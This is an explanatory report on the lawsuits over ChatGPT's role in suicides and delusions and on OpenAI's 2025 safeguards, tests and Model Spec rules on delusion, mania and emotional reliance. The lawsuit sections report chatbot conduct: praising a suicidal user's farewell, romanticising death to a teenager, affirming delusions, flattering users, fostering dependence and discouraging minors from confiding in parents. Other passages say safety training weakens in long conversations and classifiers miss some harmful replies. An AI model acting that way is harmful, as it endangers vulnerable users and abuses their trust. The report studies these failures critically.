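OpenAI responded in November, attributing what happened to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to an NBC report quoted by LexisNexis. The news site techyes reports that OpenAI also said its terms of use forbid bypassing its protective measures or using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI argued that the claims are blocked by Section 230, a US law that largely shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. That defence is awkward because OpenAI's own software wrote the replies. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had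 directed Adam to sources of help, such as suicide hotlines, more than 100 times.

The hotline messages matter, but their total number doesn't show whether they came at the worst moments or what the chatbot wrote next. The weakest part of OpenAI's answer is the word "unforeseeable". In 2020, a member of its policy team tested how its model replied to suicidal people, and by May 2025 the company was running such tests itself. OpenAI may mean that it could not foresee exactly how Adam would get around its safeguards. That claim would be narrower and easier to defend.

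OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It said the original complaint had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, it said the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Each side has accused or could accuse the other of quoting selectively, and the full transcripts would help settle that.

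In early 2026 the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a legal duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death, according to an article by lawyers on Mondaq.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) filed seven more suits in California. OpenAI had announced its new tests ten days earlier, so these suits cannot have caused that decision, but they are evidence about what users had been going through in the months before it.

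| Plaintiff or person who died | Age | Injury alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 | Death by suicide |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusional disorder |

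*From the plaintiffs' petition of November 2025, which gives two ages for Enneking.*

The law journal article quotes part of the Shamblin transcript. At about four in the morning on the day he died, he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it answered with a farewell and praise. That reply was unsafe regardless of what had happened earlier in his life. OpenAI's older tests for suicide and self-harm should have discouraged such a reply, so the case suggests a weakness in existing tests more than a subject they failed to cover.

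The families of all four people who died accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also accuse it of manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The suits are civil, and the families cite these criminal laws to argue negligence *per se*, meaning that breaking a law made to protect people counts as negligence.

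In Brooks's amended complaint, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that it would cause depression and psychosis in some users. OpenAI had warnings about emotional dependence by then. It is less clear that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause psychosis, because its classifiers in early 2025 did not look for delusions.

The lawyers petitioned for a single judge to handle all eight cases, including Raine (the petition appears with Superior Court of California's *Order re*, 2026). According to the petition, every case concerns GPT-4o and harm that began in or after April 2025. If a judge or jury accepts this, it would be some evidence that changes to the model mattered. But the lawyers chose the cases, and a firm building a case against GPT-4o would be unlikely to sue over other models.

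The petition does not provide scientific support for the lawyers' claim that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The first paper in the footnotes to that passage is a pilot study of using chatbots to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients, and another is a review of brain-imaging research on schizophrenia. Neither tested whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. Lawyers don't have to prove causation to have the cases assigned to a single judge, and these lawyers say they have hired experts. They also describe all eight injuries in nearly the same words, including "AI-related delusional disorder" for Adam Raine, although press accounts of his case concern suicide and not delusion.

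### How the litigation grew in 2026

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and added four newer cases, bringing the total to 12. One judge now manages pretrial preparation for all 12, though they may be tried separately. OpenAI supported the arrangement. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. The order halted every case until the courts assigned a permanent judge, so the Raines' case, the oldest, lost some of its lead.

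In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's federal suit, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on where and when to hear the case and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

Other people sued over the summer. A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, as reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into intense delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

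State governments also sued. Florida did so in June, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, assisting suicide and violence, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as tools for increasing engagement and building dependence. Beyond mental health, their suits also cover children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

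Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with parents or friends, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The Raines allege something similar, and OpenAI's new rule on "real-world ties" is meant to prevent behaviour close to this.

The states have one advantage over the families, who must connect the chatbot to a particular death or illness. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers can focus on whether the company's public statements were true. The states could therefore win without showing that ChatGPT made anyone ill, and such a win would do little to settle whether it does. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

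Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits on the same day as the eight states, and announced three of them on 16 October. Two of those three are Hill's and Works's, and the third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), he had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for schoolwork. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas without prompting. In late March he began to express suicidal thoughts, and the family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert anyone. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia"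 (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias's last conversations must have been with a newer model, released after OpenAI had tightened its tests. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT could still fail badly with a suicidal teenager, on the subject OpenAI had been testing longest. One case can't show how often this happens, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's evidence that newer models do better on average.

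His lawyers also say that he had no history of mental-health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is their account of the investigation, and families often don't know about a teenager's distress. Still, OpenAI would need evidence of earlier illness to answer this case the same way it answered the Raines'.

By 1 December 2026 the coordinated proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits. A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case strict product liability would not apply and the families would have to rely more on negligence. The Character.AI case offers little guidance, because the federal judge who let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead in May 2025 left open whether the chatbot was a product, and the parties later settled. None of the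 coordinated cases had produced a finding that ChatGPT caused a death or an illness.

### Did ChatGPT cause these crises, or make them worse?

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI responds to the suits in general by saying people should "reserve judgment" because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. This is self-interested but true, since a complaint gives the plaintiff's version and a lawyer has an incentive to quote the worst messages from months of conversation. OpenAI, in turn, has an incentive to present itself favorably when it counts hotline referrals.

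The reporters' nearly 50 cases can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, and people who blame a chatbot for their crisis are more likely to contact a journalist than people who had a crisis and don't. The press cases and lawsuits also overlap, since Adam Raine and Allan Brooks appear in both. The number of coordinated suits grew from 12 in February 2026 to 33 by December, which reflects publicity and the work of law firms as well as any growth in harm. In November 2025 the firms behind the petition were already investigating dozens of other potential claims.

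ChatGPT has so many users that some crises would happen during conversations with it even if it had no effect. Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time were typical of the population, that would be 40 to 120 million people. But a small harmful effect from the chatbot, repeated across that many people, could also do a lot of damage without being visible in any individual case.

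A history of mental illness is only a partial defence for OpenAI. It makes ChatGPT less likely to have been the sole cause, but a chatbot can make an ill person worse. The Californian with bipolar disorder claims this happened to him. In Torous's terms, ChatGPT would be an amplifier in his case, and he would not need to show that it can cause psychosis in healthy people. The Habib family argues that the conversations changed a healthy boy's view of life, which is a much stronger claim and will be harder to prove.

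OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT measured loneliness and dependence but not delusions, so its results can't show which of these explanations is right. A better study would compare heavy users with people who had similar histories but did not use chatbots, and follow both groups long enough to see which problem came first.

OpenAI could also look for an effect in its own records. It changed GPT-4o for huge numbers of people at once, whatever the state of their mental health. If signs of delusion became more common among existing users soon after a more sycophantic version arrived, and less common after its removal, coincidence would be a poor explanation. OpenAI would have to run its newer classifiers on old conversations, with consent and privacy protections, and allow for other changes at the time, such as news coverage that brought in new kinds of users. Such a study could estimate the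 effect across all users, but it couldn't show whether a particular person would have fallen ill without ChatGPT.

The transcripts can show whether the chatbot's replies were dangerous, if they are authentic and complete enough to make the context clear. A reply that confirms a delusion or praises a suicidal plan is dangerous whether or not the user was already ill. Altman acknowledged on X in 2025 that a very small share of users, those "in mentally fragile states", could run into serious problems.

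## What did OpenAI do between August and October 2025, and was it the lawsuits that moved it?

On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had in some instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these instances rare and said it was developing tools to detect distress better.

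That day ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. Users saw a pop-up saying they had been chatting for a while and asking whether this was a good time to stop. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither was labelled as a way to end the conversation. Still, suggesting breaks fitted the evidence, since the four-week trial with MIT had linked worse outcomes to time spent. OpenAI said it did not measure success by time or clicks, but it did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. The sycophantic April update had done well by that measure in testing.

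By then, more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped OpenAI write rubrics for judging long, complicated conversations. The company was also assembling an advisory group on mental health, youth development and how people interact with computers.

### What OpenAI admitted on 26 August

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the family. OpenAI said it had planned to share more after its next major update but now thought it important to do so at once.

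OpenAI described two layers of protection against self-harm. First, since early 2023 it has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and point people to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Second, classifiers check the models' replies, and the system blocks any that they flag as going against this training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI now admitted that each layer could fail.

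The training can weaken over a long exchange. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI did not explain why, but a likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, the tone and assumptions that have built up may influence its reply more than habits it learned mostly from shorter exchanges. OpenAI was also researching how to carry a warning from one chat to the next, so that someone who expressed suicidal intent and then opened a new chat would still get a suitable reply.

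This matters because the people in the worst trouble, Adam Raine among them, often have the longest conversations. A model can therefore pass every test made of short conversations and still fail these users.

A separate weakness was that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe content was, so the system let it through. OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds. Such classifiers typically score each reply, and the system blocks any reply that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous replies but also more harmless ones, possibly including a kind answer to someone mentioning suicide for the first time.

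The classifiers should in principle catch the model's mistakes, but they may tend to fail in the same conversations as the model. A reply that is dangerous because of what the user wrote two hours earlier may look mild on its own, and OpenAI did not say how much of a conversation its classifiers take into account.

OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long conversations, so it knew before the suit. It did not mention the weakness on 4 August, when it introduced reminders for long conversations.

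### The user who had not slept

Both layers dealt mainly with suicide and self-harm. As an example of what they missed, OpenAI described someone who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive 24 hours a day because they have realised, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible.

This may well be mania, but the user is not sad and has not mentioned dying, so nothing in the message calls for a suicide hotline. They have not asked for anything the model should refuse, and a cheerful reply would contain nothing for a self-harm classifier to block. Warmth and curiosity, which are reasonable ways to answer an unhappy person, are dangerous here. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might take the remark as play and subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

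OpenAI wanted the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and to recommend rest before the person did anything else. It said it was working on an update to GPT-5 that would calm such conversations by "grounding the person in reality".

In the same post, OpenAI named emotional reliance, mental-health emergencies and sycophancy as areas it was already working to improve. It also reported that GPT-5 gave non-ideal responses in mental-health emergencies more than 25% less often than GPT-4o. The GPT-5 system card, published 19 days earlier, included no such figure. OpenAI did not say how it got the number, but it was evidently scoring replies to people in these crises two months before it added the subject to its baseline tests.

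### The 120-day plan

Pressure grew over the following week as The Wall Street Journal reported the killing of Suzanne Adams. A mother had already written in The New York Times about her 29-year-old daughter, who had asked ChatGPT to help with her suicide note, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. On 2 September, OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days, to 31 December, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It wanted to help people in more kinds of crisis, make emergency services and experts easier to reach, connect users with people they trust, and protect teenagers better.

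The quickest change was to routing. OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive messages, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, because in its tests these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It would do this whichever model the user had picked, including GPT-4o, which was behind most of the complaints and still available to paying customers.

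Some of those customers objected. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" and explained that the company had started testing the system. It switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. A person could therefore get one careful reply and then return to GPT-4o. Routing also depends on software detecting distress, which it could miss in someone who sounds delighted, like the sleepless driver.

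On 3 October OpenAI released the updated GPT-5 Instant, as it had promised on 26 August, and began sending the sensitive messages there instead.

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September. According to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent who links an account with a teenager's can set quiet hours and switch off memory, voice mode or image generation. Linking also automatically reduces certain content, including romantic role-play and extreme beauty ideals. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team finds acute distress, it alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out.

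The alerts were a real change of policy. In August OpenAI had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. By the end of September it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

The controls work only once the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, and the teenager has to agree to that. The teenager can also unlink them later, although the parent gets a notice. Matthew Raine told senators that he and his wife had believed ChatGPT was a study tool and that its dangers were "not on our radar". Parents who believe that have little reason to set up controls. OpenAI said it was building a system to predict which users were under 18 and apply teenage settings automatically, which would help these families more.

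On 14 October OpenAI named the eight members of its advisory group in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Ars Technica found it striking that none was a suicide-prevention specialist. The council had first met only the week before, after the model update had gone out, so as a body it can't have shaped that update. OpenAI had consulted some members informally about parental controls, including the wording of the alerts, but it relied on the clinicians in its separate Global Physician Network for the model's behaviour.

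OpenAI did not finish everything in 120 days. In August 2025 it raised the idea of letting users name a trusted contact, and on 27 February 2026 it was still describing the feature as coming soon.

### What officials did

On 25 August, the day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general signed a letter pressing 11 chatbot companies, including OpenAI, over sexualised conversations with children, as 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* reports. The Tennessee Attorney General's notice, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, quotes their warning: "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Their most specific complaints were about Meta. The letter does little to explain why OpenAI began testing for psychosis or mania.

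The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, had much more power over OpenAI. Its parent was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, and it needed both officials not to object to its plan to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation. On 5 September, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, they wrote to the company's board about Adam Raine's death and the Connecticut murder-suicide. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They also reminded the board that the restructuring plan "is subject to review", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*.

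On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, voted 3–0 to order OpenAI and six other companies to hand over information (date from Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). Among other things, the FTC (2025) asked how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment" and how they make money from user engagement. The question about testing comes close to what OpenAI changed in October. But the inquiry focused on children and teenagers, and the agency used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose.

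Five days later a Senate subcommittee held what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. The witnesses included three parents. Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told the senators that on the day his family sued, OpenAI "was forced to admit that its systems were flawed". He contrasted the 120 days it now wanted with the one week in which, according to press reports, it had rushed through GPT-4o's safety testing. He asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o if it could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe, and objected that the company did not tell parents or the authorities when it detected a suicidal user. OpenAI had announced alerts for parents two weeks earlier, so his testimony can't have prompted them, though his lawsuit may have.

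Bonta told Bloomberg on 23 September that he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Sam Altman and by what OpenAI had done since the suit (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). He also said that OpenAI had a reason besides user safety to change ChatGPT, since he and Jennings were reviewing its restructuring (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). When OpenAI released the parental controls six days later, it said both attorneys general had helped inform the controls.

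The memorandum settling Bonta's conditions for the restructuring (California Attorney General, 2025) is dated 27 October, the same day OpenAI announced its new baseline tests. Jennings gave her decision a day later, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments she obtained in return. On safety matters, the new corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it. None of the listed commitments concerns mental health or emotional reliance, but the committee's power is broad enough to cover a model that encourages delusions or dependence.

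### Was it the lawsuit?

By 27 October, OpenAI faced essentially one lawsuit over these harms, since the next seven came in November. A letter in which 42 attorneys general directly raised chatbots and mental health also came too late to influence what OpenAI had done by then. It was sent in December, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

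OpenAI had begun this work before the Raine suit was filed on 26 August. On 4 August, it acknowledged failures involving delusion and dependency and mentioned its physicians' rubrics. Three days later, in the GPT-5 system card, it promised to report on how it was measuring emotional dependency and distress. It later presented the October update as fulfilling that promise.

The evidence from earlier in the year is weaker. The accounts of the puzzling emails to Altman in March and of Johannes Heidecke's June presentation both come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose article appeared months later and relied partly on interviews that the company had approved. The two episodes show that senior people were paying attention, but not that they had decided to add a launch test. OpenAI's remarks on 2 September that the work had "already been underway" and that it had begun the council and the parental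 controls "earlier this year" are weaker still, because by then it was a defendant with a motive to say so. Its 4 August post supports the claim about the council but doesn't mention parental controls.

The suit very probably changed the timing. OpenAI's defenders might cite its statement that it had planned to share more later, but that statement supports its critics about as well. By its own account, the company published early because of the recent cases. It had known about the weakness in long conversations and disclosed it on the day it was sued. Raine's word "forced" is a fair inference.

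The suit and the officials probably also affected which features came first. Adam Raine was 16, and the attorneys general, the FTC and the Senate witnesses were mainly concerned with young people. OpenAI went from not mentioning parental controls in early August to releasing them in late September. It may well have had a prototype already, and Character.AI had introduced similar controls in March, but pressure from Raine's parents and from two officials with a say over the restructuring very likely affected the schedule.

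It is harder to tell what prompted the new baseline tests. The Raine suit was mainly about suicide, which OpenAI already tested for, although the parents also alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son, which is close to emotional reliance. Psychosis and mania hardly figured in their case, but they did figure in press reports about Adams's killing, which Bonta and Jennings raised with the board. OpenAI had already named delusion and emotional dependency as problems on 4 August, before any of this. The company therefore appears to have chosen the subjects of the new tests itself, but the decision to make them standard by late October could have come from its own plans, from outside pressure, or from both. OpenAI did not explain the timing when it announced the decision. The announcement's closeness to the California memorandum may suggest a link, but large companies often publish several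 things in a week, and the tests took longer to build than a single day of negotiation would have allowed.

OpenAI also faced pressure in the opposite direction. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users and that competition had never been so intense. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could act like a friend again. Under that commercial pressure, OpenAI might have neglected a half-finished set of tests. Scrutiny from courts and regulators may have mattered more in keeping the work going than in starting it, though no public document proves this.

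OpenAI was also responding to people outside the company before 26 August. Users sent the March emails and complained about sycophancy in April. The lawsuit made the company respond faster and more publicly. Internal plans from July and early August would show whether the new tests already had a launch date, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for those plans in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

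## How does OpenAI tell emotional reliance and a mental-health crisis from ordinary use?

Before OpenAI could test for emotional reliance, psychosis or mania, it had to define what they look like in a chat. It did so in written guides called taxonomies, which describe kinds of sensitive conversation and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want. It has not published the taxonomies in full, but it has published short definitions, sample conversations and the relevant rules in its Model Spec, which are enough to decide many cases.

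### From a definition to a test

OpenAI described a five-step process in its October announcement. It maps the kinds of harm that could occur, then begins to measure them using test conversations, data from real conversations and research with users. It asks outside specialists in mental health and safety to review its definitions and policies. It then trains the model further and changes the product to reduce the risk. Finally, it measures again and repeats steps where necessary.

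The specialists reviewed definitions that OpenAI had already drafted, so it was easier for them to correct the company's choice of problems than to choose their own. They agreed with starting from psychosis and mania. If they had chosen the problems themselves, they might also have included, for example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who ask a chatbot for the same reassurance dozens of times a day. These people aren't psychotic and may not be attached to ChatGPT, but an assistant that keeps answering may be bad for them.

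OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in a taxonomy may never show up in a score. If a taxonomy wrongly classed a certain reply as acceptable, the model would learn to give it and the grader would mark it as correct. Someone judging the reply without the taxonomy, such as a clinician, would be more likely to notice the mistake.

### The user's signs and the model's mistakes

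OpenAI's prevalence estimates count signs of risk in users, while its tests score the model's replies.

| Area | Sign in the user | Wrong response by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | Possible psychosis or mania, or a less severe signal such as an isolated delusion | Confirming or building on an ungrounded belief, cheering on an impulsive plan, ignoring distress |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent, stated openly or indirectly | Encouraging or enabling self-harm, missing an indirect sign of danger, failing to point to help |
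| Emotional reliance | Exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations | Claiming a special bond, steering the user away from other people, escalating closeness unprompted, making big personal decisions for the user |

*Signs from OpenAI's October announcement; wrong responses from the Model Spec published the same day.*

A user's signs of emotional reliance and the model's mistakes can occur separately. Someone may tell ChatGPT that they have dropped their friends because it understands them better, and get a sensible reply. That user belongs in the prevalence estimate, though the model did nothing wrong. Another user may mention feeling a little lonely, which is hardly a sign of emotional reliance, and ChatGPT may make the serious mistake of answering that it wishes it could hold them. OpenAI's automated test would tend to miss this mistake because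 it uses conversations that already indicate emotional reliance, so it is better suited to catching replies that deepen an attachment than replies that start one.

OpenAI's wording for the signs also varies. It defines emotional reliance by the harm the attachment does to the user, but it says its prevalence estimate counts "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", without mentioning harm. This may be unavoidable, since a transcript rarely shows whether someone has neglected work or relationships. For suicide, the estimate of users counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the estimate of messages also includes implicit ones. The mental-health taxonomy covers isolated delusions, but the published estimate is for possible emergencies.

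### The rules in the Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) put the new rules on psychosis and mania in the Model Spec of 27 October, under the heading "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". The model should affirm the user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating "any ungrounded belief that might lead to mental or emotional distress". It should also treat indirect remarks, such as a user's suggestion that everyone would be better off without them, as possible signs of suicidal thinking.

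Under "Respect real-world ties", the model may not enter a relationship that weakens the user's ability or wish to have meaningful contact and relationships with other people. It may not "proactively escalate emotional closeness", and it should help people manage the wider world for themselves. In one example, a user wants to give up on their friends. The model may agree that a short break can be all right, but should warn that cutting everyone off could leave the user lonelier.

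Both sections have root authority, so companies that build companion apps on OpenAI's models cannot override them. The rules bar a firm like Replika from instructing the model to tell customers that it loves them as nobody else could. Such an instruction might still work, because OpenAI admits in the same document that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Under an existing section on mental health, which has lower authority, the model should not diagnose or recommend particular treatments, and should "never change or quit the conversation". The last rule is relevant to the lawsuit over Mathias Habib, whose family complains that ChatGPT did not end the conversation when he became suicidal. The rule makes sense because a suicidal person could easily take a chatbot's withdrawal as rejection. But OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so continuing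 could keep someone talking to the model when it is less reliable.

Later revisions mostly concerned teenagers. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 after the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships. It should also refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with them, according to the OpenAI release notes.

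OpenAI tightened these rules on 18 August 2026. With users under 18, the model should avoid romantic language, avoid fostering emotional dependence and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the model also shouldn't call itself a friend. In OpenAI's example reply from October 2025, ChatGPT is "really glad" that a user enjoys talking to it, which would probably break the rule on feelings if the user were under 18. The August revision also clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which may affect conversations about delusions.

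### Hard cases

OpenAI's example of emotional reliance is a user who tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the reply that OpenAI wants, ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and points out that real people can surprise and challenge them. The remark alone doesn't meet the company's definition, because the user hasn't mentioned neglecting anyone and may just have had a bad week. So OpenAI evidently wants this reply at the first hint of a preference, before anyone could know whether the attachment does harm. That seems reasonable, since the reply would hardly bother a contented user. The ending is more doubtful, because ChatGPT offers to be there at any time and asks why it is easier to talk to than people. A therapist might ask the same question, but it also keeps the conversation going.

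The user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones is an easier case, because thought insertion is a classic symptom of psychosis and he is begging for help. ChatGPT tells him that no aircraft can do this, but it takes his fear seriously and doesn't argue about whether the aircraft behaved oddly. It leads him through a calming exercise and suggests a professional, a friend or a crisis line.

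OpenAI's rules are more debatable when the user is calm. In one example from the Model Spec, a user remarks that TV newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model calls this interesting, mentions coincidence and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to match the user's thoughts. If the user is stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI marks the same reply as having "minor issues" and wants the model to suggest seeing a clinician. Distress is a sensible reason to do more, but calm doesn't show that a belief is harmless, since people can be calm because they are certain. Opening a reply by calling the idea interesting also comes close to endorsing it.

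OpenAI's example of mania is a user who has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland for the next day. The model should encourage the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one, and the approved reply includes no flights. Any one of these signs would be ordinary in a student or a new parent, and many people book trips on impulse. OpenAI has not said how many signs the model needs before it withholds information it would give anyone else.

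A lonely person who feels better for chatting every day is harder to classify. Suppose a widower talks to ChatGPT each evening. By OpenAI's definition he is not emotionally reliant unless the chats displace something, and he may have few relationships left to displace. The chats help him if they give him the confidence to ring an old friend, and probably harm him if they relieve his loneliness just enough that he stops trying to meet anyone, but his messages might look much the same either way. The rule against undermining his desire for human company doesn't help much, because nobody can measure that desire from one evening's transcript. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newsletter Platformer that memory of past conversations could give ChatGPT a better sense of how and why a person is struggling. Memory could help in this case, though the families suing OpenAI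 list memory of intimate details among ChatGPT's defects.

OpenAI doesn't define "ungrounded", so it is unclear which religious and eccentric beliefs count. Psychiatrists do not normally call a belief a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's culture or religion, but the section on delusions contains no such exception. It covers only beliefs that might lead to distress, though, which excludes some of the same ones. For example, it would not apply to a woman who takes comfort in feeling that her late mother watches over her. Other parts of the Spec require the model to present less mainstream religious traditions with respect, and allow it to explain that a theory lacks evidence without condemning it. A man who has not slept and is giving away his savings because he believes God told him to would be a much harder case, since his belief may be both sincere religion and a symptom. The model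 can at least avoid adding to such beliefs. Whether or not spirits exist, ChatGPT broke what is now the rule when it told the young mother in Maine that she could communicate with spirits from another dimension.

OpenAI allows fiction by default, and the model should help with role-play without insisting on an objective point of view, so it can help a novelist write a character whose thoughts are stolen by aircraft. The rules on delusions and real-world ties override that default, but OpenAI gives no example of the dangerous case, in which the user has stopped treating the story as fiction. "Warrior with divine purpose", the phrase that Suzanne Adams's estate attributes to ChatGPT, would be unremarkable in a fantasy game. The rule against "proactively" escalating closeness also leaves open whether an adult can ask the model to play a devoted romantic partner every night for a year. OpenAI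 has ruled out such role-play for teenagers.

### What emotional reliance is not

Sycophancy is a tendency of the model and emotional reliance is a condition of the user, so either can occur without the other. A model can praise a bad business plan to a user who has no attachment to the model, and a user can become attached to a chatbot that argues with them. The two overlap when the model agrees with a user that their friends will never understand them.

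Heavy use alone does not show emotional reliance. A translator may keep ChatGPT open for eight hours a day without any attachment to it. But OpenAI's trial with MIT linked longer use to greater dependence, so long hours are a reason to look more closely. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says it does not intend to optimise replies for "non-beneficial time-on-site". That implies that some time on the site is beneficial and leaves the company to judge which.

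OpenAI also permits companionship. The rule on real-world ties still applies when a user sees the assistant as a companion, but it doesn't require the model to talk the user out of that view. In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings, and the approved reply is that this is okay as long as the feelings don't affect real relationships or cause the person to withdraw from what matters in life.

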